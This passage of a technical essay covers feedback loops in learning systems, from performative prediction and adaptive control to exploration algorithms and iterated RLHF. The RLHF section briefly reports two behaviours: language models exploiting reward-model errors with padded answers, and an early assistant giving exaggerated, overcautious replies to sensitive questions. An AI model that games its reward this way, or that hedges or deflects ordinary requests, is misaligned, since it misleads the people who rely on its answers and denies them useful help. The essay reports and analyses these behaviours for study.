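Longer blocks waste fewer rounds on the changeover but leave fewer blocks to learn from. If $R(n)=\sqrt n$, the best block length is around $T^{1/3}$, and policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, with blocks of 100 rounds and a memory of one round, the bound on policy regret is 20,100, or 0.02 per round. With a memory of ten rounds, it is about 0.11 per round. The bound on ordinary regret would be 0.001 per round. Using the method is like waiting for a bank's applicants to adapt before judging its credit model. The method also requires an algorithm that tries the alternatives.

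Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low regret can even conflict with low policy regret. In a variation on their example, a customer chooses between two suppliers every month. A customer who has used the same supplier for the last three months earns 1/2 by staying or 1 by switching. If the last three choices were not all the same, the customer earns nothing that month. Always staying earns an average of 1/2 a month, which no strategy can beat. In each month, though, a switch would have earned 1, so a customer who always stays has a regret of 1/2 per month. A customer who switches every three months has no regret, but averages only 1/3 a month.

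The conflict disappears if both sides learn with no-regret algorithms whose choices depend little on the most recent rounds, because both then have low policy regret too. This might describe drivers who slowly adjust to a navigation app. However, the result uses a milder form of policy regret, in which only the most recent choices change, so it does not cover what would have happened if the app had given different advice for years.

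How slowly policy regret can grow depends on what the learner can assume about the reaction. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies opponents that have limited memory and follow a fixed rule that gives similar responses to similar policies. Against such opponents, policy regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the learner sees only part of the situation. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants that may be large.

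### A stable model can be the worst one

A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk, which is the loss on the data that a model's own deployment causes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can have the highest performative risk even when retraining converges.

In a simple case of their example, the loss is $\theta^2/2 - z\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and deploying $\theta$ produces the data point $z = 0.75\,\theta$. This could describe a shop that divides its display space between two rival products. A positive $\theta$ favours the first product, a negative $\theta$ favours the second, and $z$ is how much more popular the first one is. Favouring the popular product earns $z\theta$, and an uneven display costs $\theta^2/2$. People tend to buy what they see, so a product becomes more popular when it gets more of the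 display.

For a given popularity $z$, the best display is $\theta = z$. Each refit therefore multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75. If the shop starts at 1, it moves to 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on towards 0, the only stable model. But the performative risk is

$$\frac{\theta^2}{2}-0.75\,\theta\cdot\theta=-0.25\,\theta^2,$$

which is highest at 0 and lowest at 1 and −1. The shop began with a display that earned 0.25 per round, and retraining reduced its earnings to nothing.

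Retraining moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction because it treats popularity as fixed. At $\theta = 0.1$, popularity is 0.075. If popularity stayed there, the loss would rise with $\theta$ at a rate of 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.025, so the refit lowers $\theta$. But a larger $\theta$ would also make the product more popular, which changes the loss at a rate of −0.075. The true slope is therefore 0.025 − 0.075 = −0.05, so the shop should have raised $\theta$.

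The shop's regret per round goes to zero even though its policy is poor. Once $\theta$ is close to 0, popularity is close to 0 too, and every other display does worse on that data. If the shop had always used $\theta = 1$, its loss would have been −0.25 per round, so its policy regret per round approaches 0.25. A wider range of models can make this gap arbitrarily large. For example, it would be 25 if $\theta$ could go up to 10.

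Here $m = L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, so $\varepsilon L/m$ is below 1 and the feedback is weak enough for the convergence theorem to guarantee that retraining settles. In this family of examples, the stable model is the worst one whenever $\varepsilon L/m$ exceeds 1/2, so retraining is certain to converge to the worst available model when $\varepsilon L/m$ is between 1/2 and 1.

The 2020 paper on performative prediction has a more reassuring result. It proves that every stable model lies close to every optimal one:

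$$\|\theta_{\text{optimal}}-\theta_{\text{stable}}\|\le\frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{m},$$

where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the shop example $L_z$ is 1, so the bound is 1.5. No model is more than 1 away from the stable one, so a bound of 1.5 excludes nothing. Miller and colleagues point out that it is always empty in their example once $\varepsilon L/m$ exceeds 1/2. If popularity moved by only 0.05 per unit of display, the bound would be 0.1, and the shop would know that the best display is nearly even. The bound is useful, then, when people react weakly and the loss curves sharply, so that $2L_z\varepsilon/m$ is small compared with the differences between the models under consideration.

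The difference is often small. The 2020 paper also gives an example of a biased coin that becomes more likely to land on the predicted side as the forecast becomes more confident. Suppose the coin would land on that side 70% of the time if the forecast were 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that probability by a tenth of a point. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, which matches the coin's resulting probability. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands on that side only 72.5% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. The expected squared errors are 0.2006 for the stable forecast and 0.2000 for the optimal one, so a forecaster who only retrained would do almost as well. Some people might also prefer an honest forecast to one that manipulates the coin to lower the error.

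### Control theory found the problem in the 1970s

An adaptive controller estimates how a system works while controlling it. The simplest design, *certainty equivalence*, acts at each step as if the current estimate were true. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mandl showed in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth if any two candidate models make different predictions for every state and action. This condition is strict, and the route example violates it because "B costs 3" and "B costs 8" make the same prediction about A.

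Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied the case without this condition, where the controller chooses among finitely many models by maximum likelihood. They proved that the estimate settles on a model that gives the correct probabilities under the controller in use, though that model may be wrong about every other controller. This is an earlier form of the guarantee of accurate on-policy predictions, with the same limitation.

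A heating system shows how such an error can persist. Let $x$ be the difference between a room's temperature and the target, and suppose the thermostat always applies a correction of half that difference. If the records show the difference halving every hour, there are at least two possible explanations. The difference may stay constant without heating and the heater may deliver the full correction, so that the next difference is $x - 0.5x$. Or the difference may shrink by a fifth on its own and the heater may deliver only 60% of the correction, so that the next difference is $0.8x - 0.6\times0.5x$. Both equal $0.5x$, so no amount of data from this thermostat can distinguish them, but correcting by a different fraction for one hour would. For linear systems of this kind, *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* reports that least squares can settle on a false estimate with positive probability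 and leave the long-run cost strictly above the minimum.

The error also has a predictable direction. If the model is exactly right about the chosen policy, and the planner has found the best policy according to the model, then

$$\min_\pi \hat J(\pi)=\hat J(\hat\pi)=J(\hat\pi)\ge\min_\pi J(\pi).$$

The model's estimate of the lowest achievable cost is therefore either correct or too high. In the route example, the estimate is 5 and the true value is 3. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as a bias of maximum likelihood towards models with lower optimal rewards, and explains that exploration stops as the estimates begin to converge.

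Mete and colleagues argue that current *world models* have the same problem. A world model is a neural network that learns to simulate an environment so that a policy can train in the simulation. Systems such as DreamerV3 fit the simulator to real data and improve the policy on simulated data, which is certainty equivalence on a large scale. They add some randomness to the policy's actions, but often too little to find rare rewards. If the agent has never reached a reward, its simulator has no data showing that the reward exists.

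### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In game theory, a *self-confirming equilibrium* is one in which each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs, and the beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. For example, an employee who wrongly believes that the boss would refuse any request for a raise never asks for one, and so never learns that the belief is wrong.

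In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each strategy must be the best response to what the others would actually do. It is hard to say when self-confirming beliefs are harmless, meaning that they lead to the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine published a theorem in 1993 that gave a set of conditions as sufficient, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved it with a counterexample.

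QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria* applies the idea to a model in which a government fits a Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment, to its own data by least squares. The government uses the curve to set policy, and the resulting data confirm the curve even though it may be wrong.

The Lucas critique is the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical relation may break down once a government bases a new policy on it. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) found the same asymmetry as in the route example. A government that wrongly expects a new policy to work will try it and get evidence that it was wrong, but one that wrongly expects a good policy to fail never tries it, gets no such evidence, and may never correct its mistake.

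### Prices that teach the seller nothing

A seller who sets prices from a fitted demand curve can have the same problem, which economists call *incomplete learning*. Suppose a shop really sells $10 - p$ units a week at price $p$. The best price is 5, which brings in 25 a week. The shop has two weeks of data. At a price of 2 it sold 8 units, as expected, but at a price of 3 it had a slow week and sold 4 instead of 7.

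The line through these two points is $16 - 4p$, which makes customers look far more sensitive to price than they are. It puts the best price at 2, with predicted sales of 8 and revenue of 16. The shop charges 2 and does sell 8, so when it refits on all its data, the new point lies exactly on the old line and the price stays at 2. The shop misses out on 9 a week in revenue even though its sales forecasts are perfect. Real sales vary from week to week, which would move the line a little, but more sales data at one price provides almost no information about the slope.

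This case is more worrying than the two routes because the shop has only one product and a model of the correct form, so each sale is evidence about the whole demand curve. But the false line crosses the true one at the price that would be best if the false line were true, so sales at that price fit both lines. Slivkins and colleagues cite earlier proofs that greedy pricing can fail when demand is linear.

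### Airline seats and the spiral down

In all these cases the loop leaves a poor policy unchanged, but if the model has the wrong form, retraining can make the policy steadily worse. Airlines sell some seats on a flight cheaply and hold others back for customers who will pay the full fare. The number held back is the *protection level*. Under the standard rule, due to Littlewood, the airline protects one more seat as long as the chance of selling it at full fare is greater than the ratio of the cheap fare to the full fare. To apply the rule, the airline estimates full-fare demand from past full-fare sales.

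The rule assumes that full-fare customers would never buy a cheap ticket, but many people take the cheap ticket if there is one and pay the full fare if there isn't. If the airline releases a few more cheap seats, some of these customers buy them, full-fare sales fall, and the next estimate of full-fare demand is lower. The airline then protects fewer seats, and the cycle repeats. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this effect, which some practitioners already knew about.

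An earlier conference version, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), uses the example of a flight with 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a cheap fare of 0.7. On average, 50 customers who want only cheap tickets arrive first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who buy only at full fare. The airline's model has no flexible customers, only 75 who want cheap tickets followed by 75 who pay the full fare.

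The best protection level is 95 seats. The airline's model, used once and never refitted, gives 70. In ten simulated runs, the airline began by protecting all 100 seats and adjusted the level after each flight according to its full-fare sales. The level fell towards zero, the worst possible value. With almost no seats protected, the model correctly forecasts almost no full-fare sales, because nearly everyone who might have paid the full fare has bought a cheap seat or found the plane full. Ignoring random variation, revenue is about 91 per flight when 70 seats are protected and 70 when none are, so the airline would have earned more by keeping its original model, even though that model was wrong.

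## What has to be added to reach a near-optimal policy?

To find out that another policy performs better than its current one, a learner needs data that the current policy would not produce. Methods for getting such data differ in the prior knowledge they require and in how much the extra trials hurt performance.

### Sampling from an exploration distribution

Ross and Bagnell change how data is collected in the loop where a learner fits a model, plans with it and runs the resulting policy. In each round, only half of the new transitions come from running the policy, and the other half come from sampling states and actions from an exploration distribution. The learner then refits the model on all the data collected so far.

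The exploration distribution can come from an expert's demonstrations, a path that engineers want the system to follow, or an existing policy with some random actions mixed in. In the example of the two delivery routes, any distribution that includes route B is enough. The company's only record for B shows a cost of 8, but the real cost is 3. Two more trips bring the average down to 4.67, which is below route A's cost of 5, so the planner switches to B.

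The general guarantee depends on how well the exploration distribution covers the better policy. Let $c(\pi)$ be the mismatch factor, as defined earlier, between a policy $\pi$ and the exploration distribution. Let $H=\gamma C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $C$ is the range of the cost per step, and assume that the planner always finds the best policy for its model. If the learner fits a model once, to a batch from the exploration distribution, and the model's average error on that batch is $e$, then for any competing policy $\pi'$

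$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')+\frac{c(\hat\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\,H\,e .$$

For the iterative algorithm, the bound is

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')+c(\pi')\,H\,e .$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the sequence, and $e$ is the models' average error on the half-and-half data. The factor for the learner's own policy has disappeared, but the one for the competing policy remains.

The second bound follows from the earlier one on predicted costs. The model's prediction for the current policy is off by at most $H/2$ times its error on that policy's data. Its prediction for $\pi'$ is off by at most $H/2$ times $c(\pi')$ times its error on the exploration data. Since each source supplies half the data, the model's errors on the two sources add up to $2e$. The mismatch factor $c(\pi')$ is at least 1, so the two predictions are off by at most $c(\pi')He$ in total.

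Removing $c(\hat\pi)$ matters because nobody knows in advance which policy the planner will choose. A planner favours regions where the model underestimates the cost, and these often have little data. The safest batch therefore covers all situations and actions evenly, but then the mismatch factors can be as large as the number of situation-action combinations, which is 10,000 for 1,000 situations and 10 actions.

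The remaining factor can make the guarantee useless. With $\gamma=0.9$, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and an error of 0.01, $He$ is 0.9. If the exploration distribution matches the better policy exactly, the factor is 1 and the learner's total cost is at most 0.9 higher than that policy's, where total costs range from 0 to 10. With a factor of 20, the bound is 18, which is larger than any possible difference in total cost. The error would have to fall to 0.0005 to bring the bound back to 0.9.

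No-regret learning drives $e$ down towards the error of the best model in the class, even if the real system isn't in that class. If the exploration distribution is good and the policies are still poor, then no model in the class fits the pooled data well, and the engineers know they need a richer class. Batch fitting doesn't reveal this problem, since a model can fit its batch well and still fail as soon as a policy based on it runs.

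### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. One task was to hover in strong random disturbances, with or without a one-step control delay. The other was the "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a point four times with its nose pointing towards the centre. The exploration data came from small random variations around the desired path, from an expert controller, or from the expert controller with noise added to its commands. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

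The iterative algorithm beat batch fitting with all three sources of exploration data. In each version of the hovering task, batch fitting did well with only one of the sources, while the iterative algorithm eventually did well with any of them. It also learned to hover better than the expert, which relied on a linear approximation around the hovering position. The disturbances kept pushing the helicopter to places where that approximation was poor.

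Abbeel and Ng's method stopped improving on the hovering task and improved only slightly on the funnel task. It used expert data only in the first round, so if every round adds the same amount of data, the expert's share of the pool falls to 2% after 50 rounds. A model that cannot fit all the data will then be less accurate on the expert data because it mostly fits the other 98%. This is why Ross and Bagnell keep the shares of expert data and other data equal.

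These results come from a simulator, where a crash does no damage. The researchers also derived the expert controller from the simulator's true equations, which engineers would not have for a real helicopter.

### Treating untested options as good

An exploration distribution is useful only if someone already knows roughly what good policies do, but *optimism* doesn't require that knowledge. The learner assumes that each option is as good as the data allow and picks the one that then looks best. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, analyse the best-known version, the *upper confidence bound* rule. With costs instead of rewards, the rule takes each option's average cost so far, subtracts a margin that shrinks as the option is tried more often, and chooses the option with the lowest result.

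Suppose the delivery company uses a margin of $4/\sqrt n$ after $n$ trips. Route B, with one trip at a cost of 8, has a score of 8 − 4 = 4. Route A always costs 5, so its score rises from 3 after four trips to 4.03 after seventeen. That is higher than B's score, so the van tries B. B's average cost falls to 5.5 and its score to 2.67. B's score then stays below 3, so the van never goes back to A.

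In the earlier split of the extra cost into three parts, the harm came from overestimating the cost of the better policy. Optimism prevents this as long as every true cost lies within its margin, because an optimistic score then never exceeds the true cost. Under the same condition, the extra cost of a choice is at most the error in the chosen option's own score, and choosing that option provides data to correct that error. So each choice is either nearly the best or reduces the uncertainty that made it look good.

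With $K$ options and $T$ rounds, the total extra loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$, and Foster and Rakhlin prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor. A simpler method, *ε-greedy*, picks an option at random in a fixed share of rounds and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Its bound grows as $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, because it keeps trying options that the data have already ruled out. For two options and a million rounds, the two bounds are about 1,400 and 12,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

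The same idea works when actions affect later situations. The R-max algorithm assumes that an action earns the highest possible reward in a given state until the learner has tried it there often enough, so the planner seeks out actions that need more testing. Ross and Bagnell compare the data requirements for systems with finitely many states. With $\gamma=0.9$, costs between 0 and 1, and a target accuracy of 0.1, a good exploration distribution lowers the requirement in the bound by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constants. However, a later variant of R-max has a better bound than Ross and Bagnell's once there are more than 100 states.

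Optimism can also explore too much. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin's monograph, there are two treatments and, say, 1,000 types of patient. The standard treatment always earns 1/2 and the alternative always earns 0. The learner considers the true model and 1,000 false ones, one for each type, in which the alternative is perfect for that type. The learner can rule out a false model only by trying the alternative on that type, so an optimistic learner tries it once on every type and loses 500 in total.

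An optimistic learner can also miss information that is easy to get. Suppose one of 1,024 options is the best, and ten further actions each reveal one binary digit of its number but never give any reward. Taking those ten actions a few times each would be enough to identify the best option. An optimistic learner never takes them, because even its most hopeful estimate of their reward is zero, so it searches through the 1,024 options instead.

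### Randomising according to predicted gaps

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, propose a method that needs no margins. Their algorithm, SquareCB, takes the predictions of any regression model and turns them into probabilities. If $b$ is the action with the lowest predicted cost, every other action $a$ gets the probability

$$p_a=\frac{1}{K+\beta\,(\hat y_a-\hat y_b)},$$

where $\hat y_a$ is the predicted cost of $a$, and $b$ gets whatever probability is left. A larger $\beta$ means less exploration. The table shows the result for three actions.

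| Predicted cost | Probability, β = 0 | Probability, β = 20 | Probability, β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 71% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 9% | 1% |

An action that looks bad gets few trials, but if it is really the best, its prediction must be wrong by more than the predicted gap, and an error that large shows up even in a few trials. For example, suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, route A has a loss of 0.5, and route B has a loss of 0.3 but a predicted loss of 0.8. With $\beta=20$, the van takes B on one trip in eight. The squared error there is 0.25, so the mistake adds about 0.03 per round to the model's expected squared error. If the regression method guarantees that the total expected squared error is at most 14, the mistake can last for only about 450 rounds.

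This is the step that was missing from the no-regret guarantee. Under SquareCB's probabilities, every error that matters for the decision also counts against the model. For a version of the rule with slightly different constants, Foster and Rakhlin's monograph proves that in every round

$$\text{expected extra cost}\;\le\;\frac{K}{\beta}+\beta\times\text{expected squared error}.$$

If the squared errors over $T$ rounds add up to $E$, the best choice of $\beta$ is $\sqrt{KT/E}$, and the total extra loss is at most $2\sqrt{KTE}$. For two actions, a million rounds and $E=14$, this bound is about 10,600, or 0.011 per round.

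The method is part of Vowpal Wabbit, the software behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, and of Meta's Pearl library. The monograph also lists documented uses of the algorithm or its sampling rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

The guarantee assumes that some model in the class gives the right average cost for every situation and action. If even the best model has some error, *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives an additional loss per round of about $\sqrt K$ times that error, where $K$ is the number of actions. For four actions and an error of 0.01, the additional loss is 0.02 per round, ignoring constants, and more data doesn't reduce it.

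SquareCB's guarantee also compares the learner only with better choices in the situations that actually arose, so it does not imply low policy regret when choices affect later situations.

### Is refitting on the pool accurate enough?

SquareCB needs a regression method that accurately predicts each new case before seeing its outcome, even though new cases depend on earlier decisions. Ordinary refitting guarantees only that the latest model fits past cases. In *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, Foster, Han and colleagues (2024) prove that a learner can convert a sequence of models that fit the past into accurate predictions of new cases, but that no efficient algorithm can do this in general under standard assumptions about computational complexity. They also prove that the learner needs the earlier models as well as the latest one.

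The problem is easier if the situations come from a fixed distribution and only the actions depend on the learner. Simchi-Levi and Xu showed that ordinary least squares then works if the learner refits each time the total number of rounds doubles, using only the data collected since the last refit. A million rounds need about 20 refits. This is latest-only retraining with growing batches, and its guarantee in this setting is nearly the best possible because the sampling rule stays fixed between refits and keeps trying every action.

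### The price of exploration

The term $K/\beta$ in SquareCB's guarantee is the price of turning accurate predictions into good decisions when the actions have nothing to do with one another. The *decision-estimation coefficient* generalises this price to any set of candidate models. Let $\hat f$ be the current prediction of each action's cost, and let $f$ be a candidate for the truth. The coefficient is

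$$\min_p\;\max_f\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\Bigl[\,f(a)-\min_{a'}f(a')\;-\;\beta\,\bigl(f(a)-\hat f(a)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The learner chooses the probabilities $p$, and an opponent then picks the worst candidate $f$. The first two terms are the extra loss if $f$ is true. The last term subtracts an amount for what the learner would find out, since a large difference between $f$ and $\hat f$ would show up in the data. The coefficient is small if the learner can choose $p$ so that, for every $f$ that would make the extra loss large, the data would also show that $f$ differs from $\hat f$.

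An algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions draws its action from these minimising probabilities in each round. Its total extra loss is at most $T$ times the coefficient plus $\beta$ times the total squared error. For $K$ unrelated actions the coefficient is $(K-1)/(4\beta)$, and SquareCB's rule, with the right constant, gives exactly the minimising probabilities. With $\beta=50$, the coefficient is 0.005 for two actions but about 5 for a thousand, which makes the bound useless when losses lie between 0 and 1. The coefficient is much lower in the example with ten revealing actions, because the learner can put some probability on those actions.

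*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the coefficient and proved a lower bound that also depends on it, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence. The upper and lower bounds do not fully match, because the upper bound also includes the difficulty of the regression problem. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows other gaps between the bounds but leaves this one open.

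### Finding a model with low performative risk

A bank that wants the optimal model, and not just a stable one, also has to explore. Each deployment reveals how people react to one model, and the bank could treat every model as a separate option, as in the two-route problem. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that this wastes information. After deploying $\theta$, the bank has a whole dataset from $D(\theta)$, and it can calculate the loss that any other model $\theta'$ would have on that data. The only unknown is how much the data would change if it deployed $\theta'$ instead. This gives

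$$\bigl|\text{risk of }\theta'-\text{loss of }\theta'\text{ on }D(\theta)\bigr|\;\le\;L_z\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|,$$

where $L_z$ again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The result is a range for the performative risk of every model, including those that nobody has deployed.

The shop that divides its display between two products shows how much this helps. Its loss is $\theta^2/2-z\theta$, its popularity data are $z=0.75\,\theta$, and retraining leads to the worst display, $\theta=0$. Suppose the shop deploys 0 and then 1, and knows that $L_z\varepsilon$ is 0.75. The second display has a risk of −0.25. The data at 0 show that any display $\theta$ has a risk of at least $\theta^2/2-0.75|\theta|$. This bound is above −0.25 whenever $\theta$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the two deployments rule out half of all displays, including the stable one. If the shop used only the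 two measured risks and a limit on how fast the risk can change, it could rule out just the displays between −0.1 and 0.1.

Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm spreads a grid of models over the candidates that remain and deploys them one by one. After each deployment it discards every model whose lowest possible risk is above the best risk it can already guarantee. It then repeats the process with a finer grid and more data per model. The risk of its final model exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

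$$T^{-1/(d+2)}$$

after $T$ deployments, ignoring logarithms. Here $d$ is the *zooming dimension*, which is at most the number of parameters and is lower if few models come close to the best one. Halving the gap takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many deployments, which is 8 times for $d=1$ and 4,096 times for $d=10$.

Optimality therefore takes many more deployments than stability. A stable mixture of models with 10 parameters took about 70 deployments, but getting within 0.1 of the lowest performative risk could take $10^{12}$ if $d$ is 10, ignoring constants. The bound improves when people react weakly, and if they don't react at all, a single deployment leaves only sampling error. But the algorithm needs an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ as an input, and a bank would usually have to guess it. If the guess is too low, the algorithm may discard the best model.

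### Modelling how people respond

A learner needs far fewer deployments if it knows the form of people's reactions. Miller and colleagues study the case where deploying $\theta$ shifts every data point by $\mu\theta$, for some unknown matrix $\mu$. Their method has two stages:

1. Deploy a series of randomly chosen models and estimate $\mu$ by regressing the resulting data on the model parameters. Then deploy the model with all parameters at zero to collect data without any shift.
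2. Simulate the data that any other model would cause by adding the estimated shift, and choose the model with the lowest simulated risk.

The shop could deploy displays of 0.2 and 0.6 and see popularities of 0.15 and 0.45. The slope is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the simulated risk is $\theta^2/2-0.75\,\theta^2=-0.25\,\theta^2$, and the shop would choose 1 or −1, both of which are optimal.

The second stage acts as if the estimate were true. This approach, known as certainty equivalence, can leave an adaptive controller stuck. The first stage prevents that here because the learner estimates the slope from random deployments before it optimises anything.

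The alternative is *derivative-free* search, which deploys slightly altered models and moves in the direction that lowers the measured loss. It is certain to find the optimum if the performative risk is convex. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex when $\varepsilon L/m$ is at most 1/2 and the shifts meet a further condition. The 1/2 threshold is half the limit for latest-only retraining to converge. To get within $\Delta$ of the lowest risk with $d$ parameters, derivative-free search needs about $d^2/\Delta^2$ samples. The two-stage method needs about $d/\Delta$ when the data have roughly as many dimensions as the model. With $d=10$ and $\Delta=0.01$, derivative-free search needs a million samples and the two-stage method a thousand, ignoring constants.

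In the credit-scoring simulator, when people reacted weakly, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while derivative-free search was still improving after a million. Both ended with higher accuracy than retraining. When people reacted strongly, at $\varepsilon=100$, no guarantee applied. The two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, retraining improved little after about 10,000 samples, and derivative-free search failed despite extensive tuning. The simulator favoured the two-stage method because its applicants shift their features in exactly the linear way the method assumes. Real applicants might react only when close to a cut-off, and a linear fit could then lead to the wrong model.

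Jagadeesan and colleagues combine the linear form with optimism. Their learner keeps a range of plausible values for $\mu$ and always deploys the model with the lowest plausible risk. Its total extra risk grows only as $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the risk isn't convex. Since the data here depend only on the current model, this total is also the learner's policy regret.

### When a trial cannot be undone

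Exploration can do permanent harm. An optimistic learner deliberately seeks out untried actions, and a randomising learner eventually tries them too. If a fatal action has a 1% chance of being chosen in each round, the learner has a 95% chance of taking it within 300 rounds. Exploring less does not help, because the untried action might instead be the best one.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) suggests that the learner should ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical system, when it meets something unfamiliar. The learner never sees how risky its actions were, only what the mentor would do in the cases where it asks. The method also assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. If a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore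 a 3.1 mm spot that looks the same.

The algorithm usually follows a standard no-regret learner trained on the mentor's answers. It queries the mentor in a small random share of rounds, and also whenever no earlier case in which the mentor took the planned action is close enough to the current one. The no-regret learner keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps them small because the algorithm acts without the mentor only when the mentor took the same action in a very similar case.

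Help from a mentor is not enough if the mentor's behaviour is too complicated to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, each with its own right action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the learner in another. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help go to zero.

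The added risk and the share of rounds in which the system asks the mentor may go to zero very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each case, the risk falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million rounds with $n=1$, these are 0.01 and 10%. With $n=10$ they are about 0.52 and 72%, so the mentor would still be answering most of the time. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but an X-ray has far more than ten dimensions, so a practical system would need a much better measure of which cases are alike.

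*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks where actions affect later situations. Its theorem uses a comparison like policy regret, in which the learner and the mentor start in the same situation and each then faces the consequences of its own actions. The learner's average shortfall from the mentor still goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

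As in DAgger, the learner is measured only against the mentor's performance. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier result by Kosoy showing that the learner can eventually become near-optimal even if the mentor is not, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The proof requires finitely many situations and candidate models. Like a good exploration distribution, the mentor's policy includes the best actions, and it also excludes fatal ones.

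## What happens when reward models for language models are retrained this way?

Developers often train language models on people's judgements, a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to each prompt, and people pick the better one.
2. The developer fits a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a score, to these choices.
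3. The developer optimises the language model to write answers with high scores.

In iterated RLHF, people then compare the new answers and the cycle starts again. The reward model is the fitted model, and the language model is the policy. Each new reward model changes the answers people compare, which changes the data for the next reward model.

Most reward models assume that the chance of people preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

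$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{R(b)-R(a)}}.$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry* model, in which people prefer an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time and one with a two-point lead 88% of the time.

### Which mistakes do new comparisons correct?

An answer can have a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimisation favours both kinds of answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, only 1.5 points better than the mean. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality in this case, but by less than the increase in score.

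The answers get worse when optimisation leads the language model to write text unlike anything people have compared. If longer answers were usually better in the original data, the reward model may learn to score length itself highly, and the language model then writes far more than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

Retraining can correct that mistake, but not every mistake. Suppose there are three ways to answer a hard question.

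| Kind of answer | True value | First score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Long, padded guess | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Admission of uncertainty | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The language model first learns to write padded guesses. People compare these with short guesses and prefer the short ones, so the next reward model lowers the score for padding and the language model switches to short guesses. It never admits uncertainty, so people never compare an answer that does with any other, and the score for that kind of answer stays at 2. The delivery company in the earlier example missed its better route for the same reason. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may still occasionally write a low-scoring answer.

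Anthropic's early assistant had a gap of this kind. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose the *more* harmful of two replies in conversations about harmful requests, to find the model's weaknesses. The data therefore showed what to avoid but contained little about what an excellent reply looks like, such as one that explains why a request is harmful. Many of the optimised models gave the same exaggerated replies to any sensitive question, for example recommending therapy whenever someone expressed displeasure.

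### The first measurements

Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and optimised language models against them. The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

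$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

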